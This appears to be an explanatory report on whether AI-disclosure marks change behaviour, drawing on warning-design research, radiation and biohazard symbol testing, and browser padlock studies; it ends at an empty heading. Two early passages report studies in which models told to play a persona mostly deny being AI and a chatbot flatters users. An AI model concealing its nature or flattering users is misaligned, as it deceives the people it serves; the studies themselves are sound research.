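# Do visible marks that an AI is acting change how people behave?

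## What a mark must do before it changes behaviour

Makers and operators of AI systems use marks to tell people that an AI is acting or has made what they are looking at. These marks include a small label under a generated picture, a banner above a chat window, a coloured lamp on the front of a self-driving car, and a recorded sentence at the start of a phone call. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires some of these marks.

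Suppose a woman rings her electricity supplier about a bill she cannot pay. The call opens with an announcement that an automated assistant will answer, but she misses it while looking for her account number. The voice is warm and fluent, and when it suggests putting the debt on a credit card, she thinks the advice comes from a person who has handled many such cases. She is a user, a person who deals with an AI directly. Now suppose a man is waiting at the kerb as a driverless car slows towards him, with a turquoise lamp beside each headlight. He did not choose to deal with an AI and cannot ask it anything, but he must decide whether to step out. He is a bystander, someone affected by an AI that another person is using.

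Would hearing the announcement have made her safer, and does the lamp help him? More generally, do standard marks like these protect people, or at least bring their trust closer to the level the system warrants?

A visible mark is a sign people can see or hear that an AI is acting or has made something. A machine-readable mark is a signal in a file or message, such as a watermark, that software can detect but people normally cannot. An agent identifier is a credential that lets a website or other service recognise an AI program acting on someone's behalf.

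### Five steps from a mark to an act

For a mark to change what somebody does, it has to be present, and the person has to notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. These five steps are adapted from research on hazard warnings. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, in which a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver, who must attend to it and comprehend it. Whether any behaviour follows depends on the receiver's attitudes and beliefs, and then on their motivation. The five steps here combine source and channel into "present", and motivation and behaviour into "act on it". A bottleneck at any stage can stop the whole process (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001, *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning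 effectiveness in the workplace*).

A mark has to be present to change behaviour, and often it isn't. The deployer, the business that builds the AI into its own service, can leave a badge off the screen, and a phone call has no screen. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that the model itself should answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is an AI. They tested six text models with twenty phrasings of the question. Under a plain "helpful assistant" instruction, most of the models said they were AIs almost every time. An instruction to play a twenty-year-old called Jane cut the rate to under half in most of them, and an instruction never to admit to being an AI cut it below 1.5% in all six. The Jane result is more worrying for everyday use, because a company that gives its assistant a name and a personality may unintentionally stop it from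 disclosing that it is an AI.

Whether people notice a mark depends heavily on where it is. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues review, 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the file cabinet they were working with. People notice labels on social media much less often. Miotto and Helberger, in their comments on the EU's draft code of practice for AI-generated content, cite studies in which users missed them. Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue*, list poor lighting, competing information and the presence of other people among the things that can interrupt a warning. Searching for an account number can do the same. People also respond less to a mark they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation.

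A person can notice a mark and still learn something false from it. According to Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, a bare "AI-generated" label often leads people to assume that an AI made the whole thing, even where somebody only used AI to touch up a photograph. People may disbelieve a mark for other reasons. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, which applies C-HIP to computer security, adds a component for interference, because an attacker can block or fake a mark. People who have seen an indicator give false alarms also take it less seriously afterwards.

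AI marks have a weakness of their own at the last step. Cranor separates warnings, which alert people to act at once to avoid a hazard, from notices, which describe something and leave the reader to judge it. Most AI marks are notices. Wogalter and colleagues list four parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as "danger", the hazard, the consequences and an instruction. "This chatbot is AI, not human" contains none of them. It is an identity disclosure, which states only that the other party is an AI. An intent disclosure, which states what the AI has been set to achieve (selling a payment plan, say), comes closer to naming a hazard.

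For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal quarrel with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner that only disclosed that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on anything they measured. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong slightly lowered trust. But it did not reliably change the chatbot's influence on how far people thought themselves in the right, or on how willing they were to repair the quarrel.

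Losses compound from one step to the next. The figures in this table are invented, and each share applies only to the cases that passed the previous step.

| Step | Share that passes | Left out of 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.6 | 600 |
| Noticed | 0.5 | 300 |
| Understood | 0.7 | 210 |
| Believed | 0.9 | 189 |
| Acted on | 0.3 | 57 |

The product is about 0.06. Although no single step looks disastrous, the mark changes what happens in only about 57 of every 1,000 encounters, or roughly one in eighteen. Making everyone believe the mark would raise that number only to 63, whereas making everyone notice it would raise it to 113. Redesigning the icon cannot raise it past 600 while four encounters in ten carry no mark.

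A Western Australian campaign promoting the arts as good for mental health lost part of its audience at each stage. Davies, Pescud and colleagues (2025), in *Good Arts, Good Mental Health®*, surveyed 661 people afterwards. Of these, 157 were aware of the message, 77 of the 157 could explain it, 75 of the 77 agreed with it, and 54 of the 75 said it made them think of doing something about it. Only 8% of the sample therefore got as far as considering action. Planners of such campaigns expect these losses. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* adopts the persuasion theorist McGuire's assumption that every stage loses part of the audience, so only very high exposure produces a measurable effect in a population.

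The chain is a simplification, and Cranor warns that people may skip or repeat steps. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that an AI label can alter how viewers process a face as soon as they see the label, before they have fully evaluated the face. The multiplication also ignores people who would have acted sensibly anyway, such as a cautious pedestrian who waits for any car to stop, whether or not it has a lamp. A mark's effect is the difference between what people do with it and what similar people do without it, so a study needs an unmarked comparison group.

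### Four aims that need different tests

People who call for AI marks want at least four different things from them, and a mark can deliver one while failing at another.

One aim of a mark is to inform people. On this view the woman on the phone has a right to know what she is talking to, and the mark succeeds once she understands and believes it, even if she then follows the advice. A mark meant to prevent harm succeeds only if the final step also happens and behaviour changes, so that the debt stays off the credit card or the man stays out from under the car. The stronger banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had some success at informing people but failed as a way to prevent harm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that such labels may give a false sense of protection.

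Calibrating trust means bringing how much people rely on a system closer to how much they should. This can require more trust as well as less. For example, if a self-driving car always stops for pedestrians, a pedestrian whose trust is well calibrated steps out sooner.

Deterring deception differs from a mark's other purposes because it works on the sender. Gausen and colleagues argue that if models reliably disclosed that they were AI when asked, a fraudster would have to risk the question or spend effort suppressing the answer. Such a mark could help even if most people never asked. But disclosure can also bring a penalty. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less as a result. This gives honest users of AI a reason to keep quiet, while a determined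 liar avoids the penalty by not disclosing.

Helberger and colleagues similarly distinguish between transparency, better judgement and giving people control, and argue that each needs its own design. Control, for instance, requires a way to filter out AI content, which a label alone does not provide.

### Why lower trust is not better calibration

A label that makes people more sceptical succeeds only if it lowers their belief in false claims more than in true ones, though many studies count greater scepticism itself as success. The usual measure is discernment, which is average belief in true claims minus average belief in false ones. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) explains that a test has to include both kinds of claim because an intervention is meant to help people tell them apart.

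Suppose people rate the believability of unlabelled true claims at 70 out of 100 and unlabelled false claims at 40. Discernment, the difference between the two ratings, is 30 points. When every claim is labelled, the ratings fall to 60 and 30. People now believe both kinds of claim less, but discernment is still 30 points, so they are no better at telling them apart. A study that showed people only the false claims would have reported a ten-point improvement.

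A label about origin can improve discernment if a larger share of false claims than of true claims carry it. Suppose the label lowers belief in each claim that carries it by *d* points, and that a share *f* of false claims and a share *t* of true claims carry it. Discernment then rises by *d* × (*f* − *t*). If *d* is 10, and half of false claims and a fifth of true claims are labelled, discernment rises by 3 points. If AI content is just as likely to be false as other content, *f* equals *t* and discernment doesn't improve.

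Labels can also affect belief in unlabelled content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with generated images, but also made people doubt true claims illustrated that way and more readily accept false claims illustrated with human-made images.

A selective effect is possible, though the best example here comes from teaching rather than a label. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a briefing on the strategies behind misinformation that lowered belief in false claims by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale and left belief in true ones unchanged. That result was exploratory, and the average gain in discernment was not statistically significant.

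Reliance on advice works the same way, except that whether a mark helps also depends on how often the AI is right. If an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, a user who follows 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones follows 72 right answers and 12 wrong ones. If a warning label cuts both rates by 15 percentage points, the user follows 60 right answers and 9 wrong ones, losing 12 right answers and avoiding 3 wrong ones. If the AI gets only 20 right, the same label makes the user lose 3 right answers and avoid 12 wrong ones. In both cases, the gap between the two rates stays at 30 points. A blanket cut in reliance can therefore help when people trust a poor system too much, but it cannot teach them which answers to trust.

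Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people, who answered two hard logic questions from a law-school entrance exam and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a language model that was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The study compared plain advice with three altered versions: one added a reminder to verify the advice, one highlighted uncertain words, and one only implied the answer. The alterations mostly reduced reliance on good and bad advice alike. Only the reminder improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions.

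Their measure is the rate at which people follow good advice divided by the rate at which they follow bad advice. In the invented example above, this ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.67 even though the gap between the two rates stays the same. Two studies with identical data could therefore disagree about whether a label helped, if one used the ratio and the other used the gap. The reminder's success on the logic questions does not depend on which measure is used, because people there followed more of the good advice and less of the bad.

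### Intentions, laboratory choices and field behaviour

Wogalter and colleagues consider real-world compliance the best evidence on a warning. Measuring it is often too expensive or dangerous, so researchers ask people what they would do instead. For example, they can't send pedestrians in front of cars to test a lamp. Stated intentions are the weakest of the common measures of behaviour, because stating an intention takes no effort. Ibrahim and colleagues' findings on repairing a quarrel rely on stated intentions, and nobody checked who apologised.

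Laboratory behaviour is better evidence, because Bo and colleagues' participants made actual choices with a little money at stake. But an experimenter who puts the mark in front of people and pays them to attend to it has already taken them through the first two steps. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness* calls this "forced exposure" and says communication research easily overlooks it. The Australian survey shows how much it can matter. Davies and colleagues explained the campaign's message to everyone before asking about intentions, and 42% of all respondents then said it made them think of doing something. Only 8% said this and had also noticed the message, understood it and agreed with it.

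Measuring behaviour in the field has the great advantage of testing all five steps together, but a null result does not show which step failed. Laboratory studies can identify that step, so it is worth doing both. Field tests are scarce, however. Wogalter and colleagues wrote in 2002 that very few warnings in use had ever been evaluated, and in 2026 Miotto and Helberger were still recommending that the EU test its icons on users before putting them into service.

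## Radiation and biohazard signs: are warning symbols understood across cultures?

Unlike most warnings, the red radiation triangle of 2007 was properly tested before people had to rely on it. The polling firm Gallup showed five candidate designs to people in eleven countries for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sets standards for radiation safety. The IAEA wanted a new sign because people had died after handling metal that carried the old one. They had not known what it meant, so the old sign had failed at the third step in the chain, understanding.

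### From the laboratory to the scrapyard

The old radiation sign is the trefoil, three blades around a small circle. ORAU's *Radiation Warning Symbol (Trefoil)*, a history from a consortium of American universities, traces it to a few people doodling at the University of California's radiation laboratory in Berkeley in 1946. Nels Garden, who headed a group there, wrote that the design was meant to represent activity radiating from an atom. The first signs were magenta on blue. Garden liked magenta partly because its high price would discourage others from using it, and he disliked yellow because so many signs already had it.

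But blue faded outdoors, and most workers thought it was the wrong colour for a warning. In 1948 staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory stapled magenta trefoils to cards of various colours. A committee looked at them outdoors from twenty feet away and chose yellow. American standards and regulations had fixed the design by the late 1950s. Most other countries print the trefoil in black on yellow.

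The Oak Ridge committee was judging how well the sign stood out. It hardly mattered then whether strangers would understand the trefoil, because it was meant for laboratories and similar places, where everyone with access had learned its meaning. Radioactive material later spread to hospitals, farms and factories, as the IAEA's *How Are Universal Ionizing Radiation Symbols Used Around the World?* (2023) explains, and the trefoil came into use there too.

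According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Samut Prakarn* (2002), several people in Thailand got into an unsecured store in late January 2000 and partly dismantled the head of an old cancer-treatment machine, which contained radioactive cobalt. The head carried a trefoil, which they did not recognise, and a warning label in a language they could not read. They took it to a junkyard to sell as scrap. A worker there cut into it with a torch, and the cobalt source fell out without anyone noticing. Ten people received high doses of radiation, and three of them, all junkyard workers, died within two months.

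The sign was only one of many failures. The hospital had sold the machine without telling the regulator, and the buyer, who had no licence for it, had moved it to the unsecured store. By then, a sign that the scrap collectors understood would have been the only safeguard left. Still, the IAEA concluded that the most dangerous sources might need a more intuitive sign, and that any words on these sources should be in a language local people understand. But MacKenzie notes in *New Radiation Warning Sign* that some accidents happened because people could not read at all.

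### Choosing a sign in eleven countries

The IAEA wanted a symbol that would make people of any age or education keep away. Its designers tested fifty designs on pupils at the Vienna International School, who came from more than eighty countries. Many were too young to read. According to the IAEA Bulletin (2007), many of the children took the trefoil for something harmless, such as a propeller, and yellow meant "caution" to them but not "danger". The results helped the designers cut the list to five, and IAEA member states checked the designs for unfortunate religious, cultural or historical associations.

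Gallup's local staff then showed the five designs to 1,650 people in Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Ukraine and the United States. They interviewed men and women of different ages and levels of schooling, in towns and the countryside, and asked how they would react to each sign. The vast majority did not know what the trefoil stood for. In India, Brazil and Kenya, only 6% recognised it.

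Carolyn MacKenzie, the IAEA radiation specialist who followed the fieldwork, said people saw at once that the new symbols meant something bad, but did not understand what the threat was. Many thought of AIDS, electricity or poison, and some thought of traffic. All the designs suggested caution, but only the skull and crossbones made people think of death.

The winning symbol combined three pictures on a red triangle: a trefoil giving off rays, a skull and crossbones, and a running figure. It could work even if people didn't understand radiation, because a scrap collector who runs away from a cobalt source thinking it is poisonous is as safe as one who knows some physics. At the launch, MacKenzie said that the agency could not "teach the world about radiation" but could warn people for the price of a sticker (IAEA, *New Symbol Launched to Warn Public About Radiation Dangers*, 2007).

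The IAEA Bulletin reports no important differences by country, sex, age, education or size of community. This is encouraging, but the sample was too small to settle the matter. If Gallup divided it evenly, there were 150 people per country, which is enough to detect a gap of 20 percentage points between two countries but quite likely to miss a gap of 10. The Bulletin also gives no comprehension score for the winning sign. It shows only that the sign beat four others, based on how people told an interviewer they would react.

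Some companies did not want the sign because they feared it would frighten the public and turn people against anything radioactive. Their resistance eased when MacKenzie explained that the sign would go only on large, dangerous sources. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the design in its standard *Ionizing-radiation warning* (2007), which recommends it for sources that can kill or seriously injure, including food irradiators and cancer-treatment machines.

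The trefoil remains the general sign for radiation, and the red triangle is a further warning for people the trefoil did not stop. Where practical, the triangle goes under the device's cover, so that people see it only if they start taking the device apart. The standard forbids it on building doors, freight containers and the outside of transport packages.

### A sign that began with no meaning

Forty years earlier, the designers of the biohazard sign took almost the opposite approach. From 1966 Charles Baldwin, an environmental health engineer at Dow Chemical, toured American laboratories under a contract with the National Cancer Institute. *The Biohazard Warning Symbol* (Shea, 2025) recounts that his team found many homemade signs for infectious material but no standard one. The Navy used a pink rectangle and the Army an inverted blue triangle. Baldwin wanted a single replacement that was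 "memorable but meaningless, so we could educate people as to what it ..." (quoted by the design programme 99% Invisible).

Dow's artists drew more than forty designs. The team mixed six of them with eighteen familiar signs, such as the dollar sign and the Chevrolet logo, and asked 300 people in 25 American cities to guess what each one meant. A week later the same people saw sixty symbols and picked out the ones they remembered. People made the fewest guesses about the winning design's meaning, and it was one of the two they remembered best. One of Baldwin's six criteria was that the sign should be acceptable to people of various ethnic backgrounds, but the team tested the designs only in the United States.

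The biohazard sign suggested very little to anyone at first, so people had little to unlearn, unlike those who see a propeller in the trefoil. But its meaning has to come entirely from teaching, and not much teaching seems to have happened outside the laboratory. Collins, Lerner and Pierman (1982), in *Symbols for Industrial Safety*, tested the sign fifteen years after Baldwin and a colleague presented it in the journal *Science*. None of the 86 American industrial workers who saw it gave a fully correct definition, and only two of 61 people unfamiliar with workplace hazards did. Wrong answers included radiation, rotating blades and a spacecraft.

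Laboratory staff, the people Baldwin had in mind, would presumably have done much better. Shea writes that the sign conveys danger in every language but cites no measurement, and recalls assuming as a teenager that the stickers in the doctor's office were for a hardcore band called Biohazard. The sign may be better known now because zombie films and video games often use it, but people can recognize a symbol without knowing what to do when they see it on a bin.

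### How testers score a symbol

Collins and colleagues used an open-ended test, in which people write down what they think a symbol means. ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014) sets out the international method, which is also open-ended. Each person sees one version of a symbol, with a photograph or a few words about where it would appear, and answers "What do you think this symbol means?" If the symbol calls for action, the person also answers a question about what they should do. "Don't know" is an acceptable answer, and the score is the percentage of people who get the meaning right.

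Under the *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), written for a redesign of American safety symbols, vague answers are not enough. For a sign about moving gears, "gears and hand" is a poor answer because it describes the picture without showing that the person understood the danger. Multiple-choice tests are easier, since people can rule out silly options or recognise an answer they could not have produced. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) dropped multiple-choice tests from its safety-symbol standard in 2022, according to the trade magazine In Compliance.

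The protocol also quotes a draft of the ANSI standard, which requires at least 85% correct answers and at most 5% critical confusions. A critical confusion is an answer that reverses the intended meaning, so acting on it could put a person in danger. Under ISO's test method, the committees that adopt symbols set the pass mark and decide how many countries to test in.

The trefoil failed both parts of the ANSI test among people unfamiliar with workplace hazards. Collins and colleagues found that only 30% of the 53 who saw it understood it, and 11%, about six people, thought it marked a fallout shelter, a mistake that could lead them towards radiation when they were trying to escape it. Among 94 industrial workers, 59% understood the trefoil and 3% made the shelter mistake. According to ORAU, American civil defence officials had planned to put the trefoil on shelters, but the idea was rejected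 because a shelter represents safety. They instead used another round pattern with three black and three yellow sections, which was evidently too similar to the trefoil.

People understood pictures of a person getting hurt much better. When Collins and colleagues counted partly correct answers, 94% of workers and 95% of the other group understood a picture of a hand caught in gears. A drawing of corrosive liquid dripping on a hand and a surface also passed 90% in both groups on the same scoring, but a bandaged hand, meant to show the same hazard, made many people think of first aid. Flames were also poorly understood, because people often thought the sign meant that a fire was already burning, rather than that something could catch fire.

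These results were all American, and an average over several countries can hide a failure in one of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose testers show a new sign meaning "do not enter" to 200 people in each of five countries.

| Country | Correct | Critical confusions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 1% |
| B | 92% | 1% |
| C | 91% | 2% |
| D | 90% | 1% |
| E | 63% | 18% |
| Average | 86% | 4.6% |

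The sign meets both criteria, with 86% correct answers and 4.6% critical confusions. But in country E, 36 of the 200 people thought it invited them to go in. The average also gives the five countries equal weight. If half the people who see the sign live in country E, about 77% of everyone who sees it will understand it and nearly 10% will take it to mean the opposite. Testing in more countries does not fix this unless the sign has to pass in each one.

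When people don't understand a symbol, ISO suggests adding text in their language or explaining the symbol in manuals and training. It is unclear how much this helps. Industrial workers understood the trefoil about twice as often as other people, which suggests that experience helps, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Another hint comes from Mr. Yuk, a face used to teach American children about poison. About 52% of the people unfamiliar with workplace hazards understood it, compared with 20% of the workers. Collins and colleagues suggest that the first group, who were generally younger, may have seen the television advertising. Even so, more people in that group understood the skull and crossbones than Mr. Yuk. Neither comparison was an experiment in teaching people a symbol. Collins and colleagues concluded from the trefoil's poor results that years of informal exposure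 are not enough.

### What an AI mark can borrow

Like radiation, AI has no obvious picture, so people would have to learn an abstract AI icon, much as they had to learn the biohazard sign. Letters help only those who know them, and "AI" becomes "IA" in French and Spanish, which is awkward for an icon meant for all of Europe. On a screen or a phone line, software can often present the words in the user's own language, which a label on a metal box can't do. A coloured lamp on a car has no words to translate, so pedestrians must learn what the colour means.

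It is harder to say what people should do once they have understood the sign. If the red triangle works, it works because everyone who uncovers it should do the same thing. The right response to AI depends on the situation. The woman who rings her electricity supplier should probably check the advice about her credit card, but she can safely rely on what the same assistant tells her about the office's opening hours. The man at the kerb may need to wait for one driverless car and cross in front of another. If testers showed these people a general AI icon and asked the second ISO question, what action they should take, the testers could not mark any answer as correct.

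This also means that misunderstandings are a bigger problem for AI marks than for the radiation sign. Someone who mistakes the radiation sign for an electricity warning still runs away. Someone who thinks an AI label is a fraud warning may reject good advice, and someone who thinks it means that software has checked the content may trust a false claim more because of it. If the label is meant to encourage checking, that second mistake would be a critical confusion, and a test that reported only how many people knew the letters "AI" would not detect it.

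A narrower mark could avoid some of these difficulties. The IAEA used its triangle only for radiation sources that could kill, and placed it where someone was about to reach one. The electricity supplier could likewise warn callers when its assistant suggests borrowing: "This is an automated suggestion. Compare the cost with a payment plan before you use a credit card." Testers could check whether callers understood the warning, and then whether they made the comparison.

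A general AI label is likely to appear far more often than a radiation sign. Nels Garden hoped that expensive magenta ink would keep the radiation sign's colour rare, but an AI label costs almost nothing to display. Somebody who uses chatbots and social media all day could see dozens of them.

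## Browser warnings and padlocks: what happens to marks seen every day

Browsers have displayed security marks since the 1990s, and someone who works on the web all day may see hundreds of them. Browser makers can also record what users do after seeing a mark, on a larger scale than any laboratory can. This makes browsers a good place to study how people respond to a mark once it is no longer new.

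### How a response fades and returns

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. Scientists have found it in every organism they have studied, from single-celled protozoa to people, as Vance, Kirwan and colleagues note in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017). Habituation saves energy, because an animal that reacted to every harmless rustle would have less left for real dangers.

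Vance and colleagues use a theory in which the brain forms a model of a signal the first time it appears. Each later time, the brain automatically compares the signal with the model and responds less if the two match. Attention should therefore fall as the signal repeats, partly recover after a break because the memory has faded, and return when the signal changes enough that it no longer matches the model. They see habituation to warnings as involuntary rather than careless, so simply telling people to pay attention may not help much.

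Habituation can also spread to new signals that resemble old ones. Krol and colleagues (2012) found that 81% of people in a laboratory study ignored a download warning, and 56% of those who ignored it later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. People could likewise ignore an AI notice that looks like a cookie banner, even the first time they see it.

### Five days in a brain scanner

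Most earlier experiments ran all the repetitions in one session, so they could not show the effect of a night's rest. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people, aged 19 to 29, at the same time each day for five consecutive days. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

Each day the participants saw 20 computer warnings four times each in the same form. They saw another 20 in four different forms: with an added symbol, on a red background, jiggling, or zooming in. The researchers mixed these with pictures of ordinary software, for 260 images in all, and showed each for three seconds. Some of the software pictures were new every day, which let the researchers tell habituation from tiredness. To keep participants engaged, the researchers had them rate how serious each warning was.

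Attention dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling through the week. People's eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth, a fall of about a fifth. Some attention came back overnight, but not enough to make up the loss, and by the last day the scans showed no statistically significant recovery. Attention fell more slowly when the warnings changed in appearance. The researchers had also expected these changes to improve recovery from one day to the next, but they did not.

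The experiment tested 15 young people who lay in a scanner with nothing at stake, and few computer users see 160 warnings a day. It also measured only attention. People can glance at a familiar warning and still respond correctly, just as drivers stop at a red light without studying it.

### Three weeks in an app store

To observe how people behaved, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and recruited students to review its apps. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to install three of ten apps and rank them. They believed the study was about how people rank apps and that the store had nothing to do with the researchers.

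Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four before they started. The instructions warned that anyone who reviewed too many dangerous apps might lose course credit.

Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part long enough to count. For 55, the warning always looked the same. The other 47 saw a warning that changed each time, drawn from 16 designs, half of them animated. Both groups at first refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, refusals had fallen to 55% in the group with the fixed warning, but only to 76% in the group with the changing one.

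The statistical model behind these results estimates the effect of each repeated warning. Refusing 87% of risky apps means odds of about 6.7 refusals to one installation. Each further warning cut those odds by about 2.7% if the warning was fixed and by about 1.2% if it changed. Over the 71 warnings the average student saw, the odds fall to about 15% of their starting value with the fixed design and 43% with the changing one. That implies refusal rates of roughly 50% and 74%, close to the students' actual rates.

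A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusal. The evidence is weaker, because the result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that a break lowers those odds.

Of the five steps, understanding seems to have survived. After the three weeks, students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7, against 2.0 for the harmless ones. More likely, students stopped noticing the warning, though they may also have believed it less, because nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of the group with the changing warning, whose response declined much less. That is a good argument that appearance mattered, but the harmless outcomes might still explain part of the decline in both groups.

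The students were also doing an assigned task for credit and up to $40, and nearly a quarter of those who started had dropped out. Still, the warnings appeared on their own phones at a realistic rate of about five a day. Someone who uses several AI products could see 71 AI labels in a couple of days, although labels on posts and images may not lose their effect at the same rate.

### The cost of changing the look

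A changing design holds attention because people never form a stable model of it. But a standard sign needs that stable model, because people learn what an abstract symbol means by seeing the same shape repeatedly. If an AI icon's shape and colour kept changing, people would pay it more attention but might never learn what it meant. Changing the icon would probably also help forgers, because nobody would know what the genuine mark looked like.

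*Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) describes how Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned one of the warnings in Google's Chrome browser. They gave it a grey background and kept red for warnings about malicious software and fake websites, which are more reliable and rarely false alarms. Turning warnings red at random to keep people alert would erase this distinction.

One compromise would be to keep the symbol and the words the same while varying the frame, position or movement around them. The app store designs did something like this, since the list of permissions stayed readable throughout. But those students could read the warning from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can learn an unfamiliar icon while everything around it keeps changing.

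Designers can also show a mark less often. The mark can then keep its standard appearance, and people's attention to it has time to recover. But designers have to decide which encounters need a mark, and they can't use this approach where the law requires one every time.

### What people thought the padlock meant

The padlock in a browser's address bar meant that the connection to the website was encrypted, so nobody in between could read or alter the data. It did not mean that the website was honest, since a thief can run a fake bank website over an encrypted connection.

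Browsers introduced the padlock in the 1990s, when encryption was rare enough to be worth pointing out. Even in 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported it. By 2023, more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows were encrypted, according to *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) on the Chromium Blog, which Google's browser engineers write. Nearly all phishing sites, the fake sites that criminals use to collect passwords, were encrypted too. A mark that appears almost equally often on honest and fraudulent sites cannot help people tell them apart, just as a label on both true and false claims does not help people judge which are true.

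Most people took the padlock as a sign of safety. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), asked 1,880 American Chrome users what it meant and let them choose several answers. Although 70% said the connection was secure, 74% said the website was secure, and 51% said it was safe to enter data. Only 11% chose the secure connection alone. In Britain, Fiona Carroll and colleagues found that only 5% of adults understood the padlock, as Carroll reported in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* (2023).

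The 11% includes only people who knew what the padlock meant and added nothing false. Another 59% knew the right meaning but also thought the padlock guaranteed things it did not. Those false beliefs were dangerous because a phisher wants visitors to think it is safe to enter data. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2019) in which more people clicked on phishing links or gave passwords to phishing sites when the browser showed signs of encryption.

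In the 2022 survey, participants also looked at a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop and said whether they would probably continue with an order. With the padlock, 74% said yes, compared with 53% when a neutral settings icon replaced it and 50% when there was no icon.

The effect may look large partly because the researchers had just asked people to judge whether the shop was trustworthy and secure. Even then, only 44% of those who could see the padlock mentioned it. The fall came largely from the minority who noticed that it was missing. Among people shown no icon, 17% of those who mentioned the padlock's absence said they would continue, against 61% of the rest. In a laboratory study by Schechter and colleagues (2007), every participant typed in a banking password after the researchers had removed the padlock. The studies differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that the intentions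 people stated in the survey overstate the effect on behaviour.

Google replaced the padlock with the settings icon in Chrome 117, scheduled for September 2023. On the Chromium Blog, it gave the misunderstanding as one reason and added that many users never realised they could click the padlock for more information. In an earlier trial, people with the new icon opened the controls behind it more often.

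Chrome continued to warn people about unencrypted connections. Once nearly every page was secure, it made more sense to mark the exceptions. The same could happen to AI labels if most writing and images come to involve some AI, since a label on almost everything would no longer help people choose what to check.

### The company name that few people missed

The padlock did not identify who ran a website. Extended-validation certificates, which arrived in 2007, were an attempt to disclose that identity for businesses. Before issuing one, a certification company checked that the applicant was a genuine legal entity. Browsers then displayed the entity's name and country beside the web address, typically in green, as in "Bank of America Corporation (US)", an example from Princeton CITP's *Web Browser Security User Interfaces*. Supporters hoped that a bank's customers would notice if the name was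 missing from a fake site.

For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the name from 1% of the people using Chrome's standard version and compared them with another 1% who could still see it. Each group contained millions of browsers. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, report what the two groups did:

| Measure | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
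| Saved card details used, when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Page visits that ended with a closed tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Security panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. It may mean that the name made people curious, or that they clicked it by accident because it is so large. Of the twenty most visited sites with these certificates, one had slightly fewer visits when the name disappeared.

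This is very strong evidence that people did not rely on the name, because the users were browsing as usual and did not know they were being tested. But it covers only one kind of attack, a perfect copy of a website at a convincing address. A missing name might still have helped someone who was already suspicious. The researchers also could not see some details, such as whether people typed in a throwaway password.

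Thompson and colleagues also ran surveys in which they showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC. For some people, they changed the country beside the company's name to Mexico, Russia or Brazil. No more than 8% of any group remarked on the country, and the change had no detectable effect on how comfortable people felt about logging in. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come at the second step, noticing the mark.

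Even people who noticed the name could be confused or misled by it. The personal finance site Mint appeared as "Intuit Inc.", the legal name of its owner, which would have puzzled customers who knew only the brand. One security researcher set up a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different American state from the well-known payments firm and obtained a valid certificate with that name, which was accurate but would have misled almost anyone.

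Making the web address more prominent did not help either. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google sign-in page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com, a link-shortening service. Asked to identify the website, 85% said it was Google. Six new ways of displaying the address made no significant difference to participants' willingness to log in. In 2019 Chrome 77 moved the company name into a panel that users had to open, as The Register reported in *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome*.

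### Warnings that interrupt

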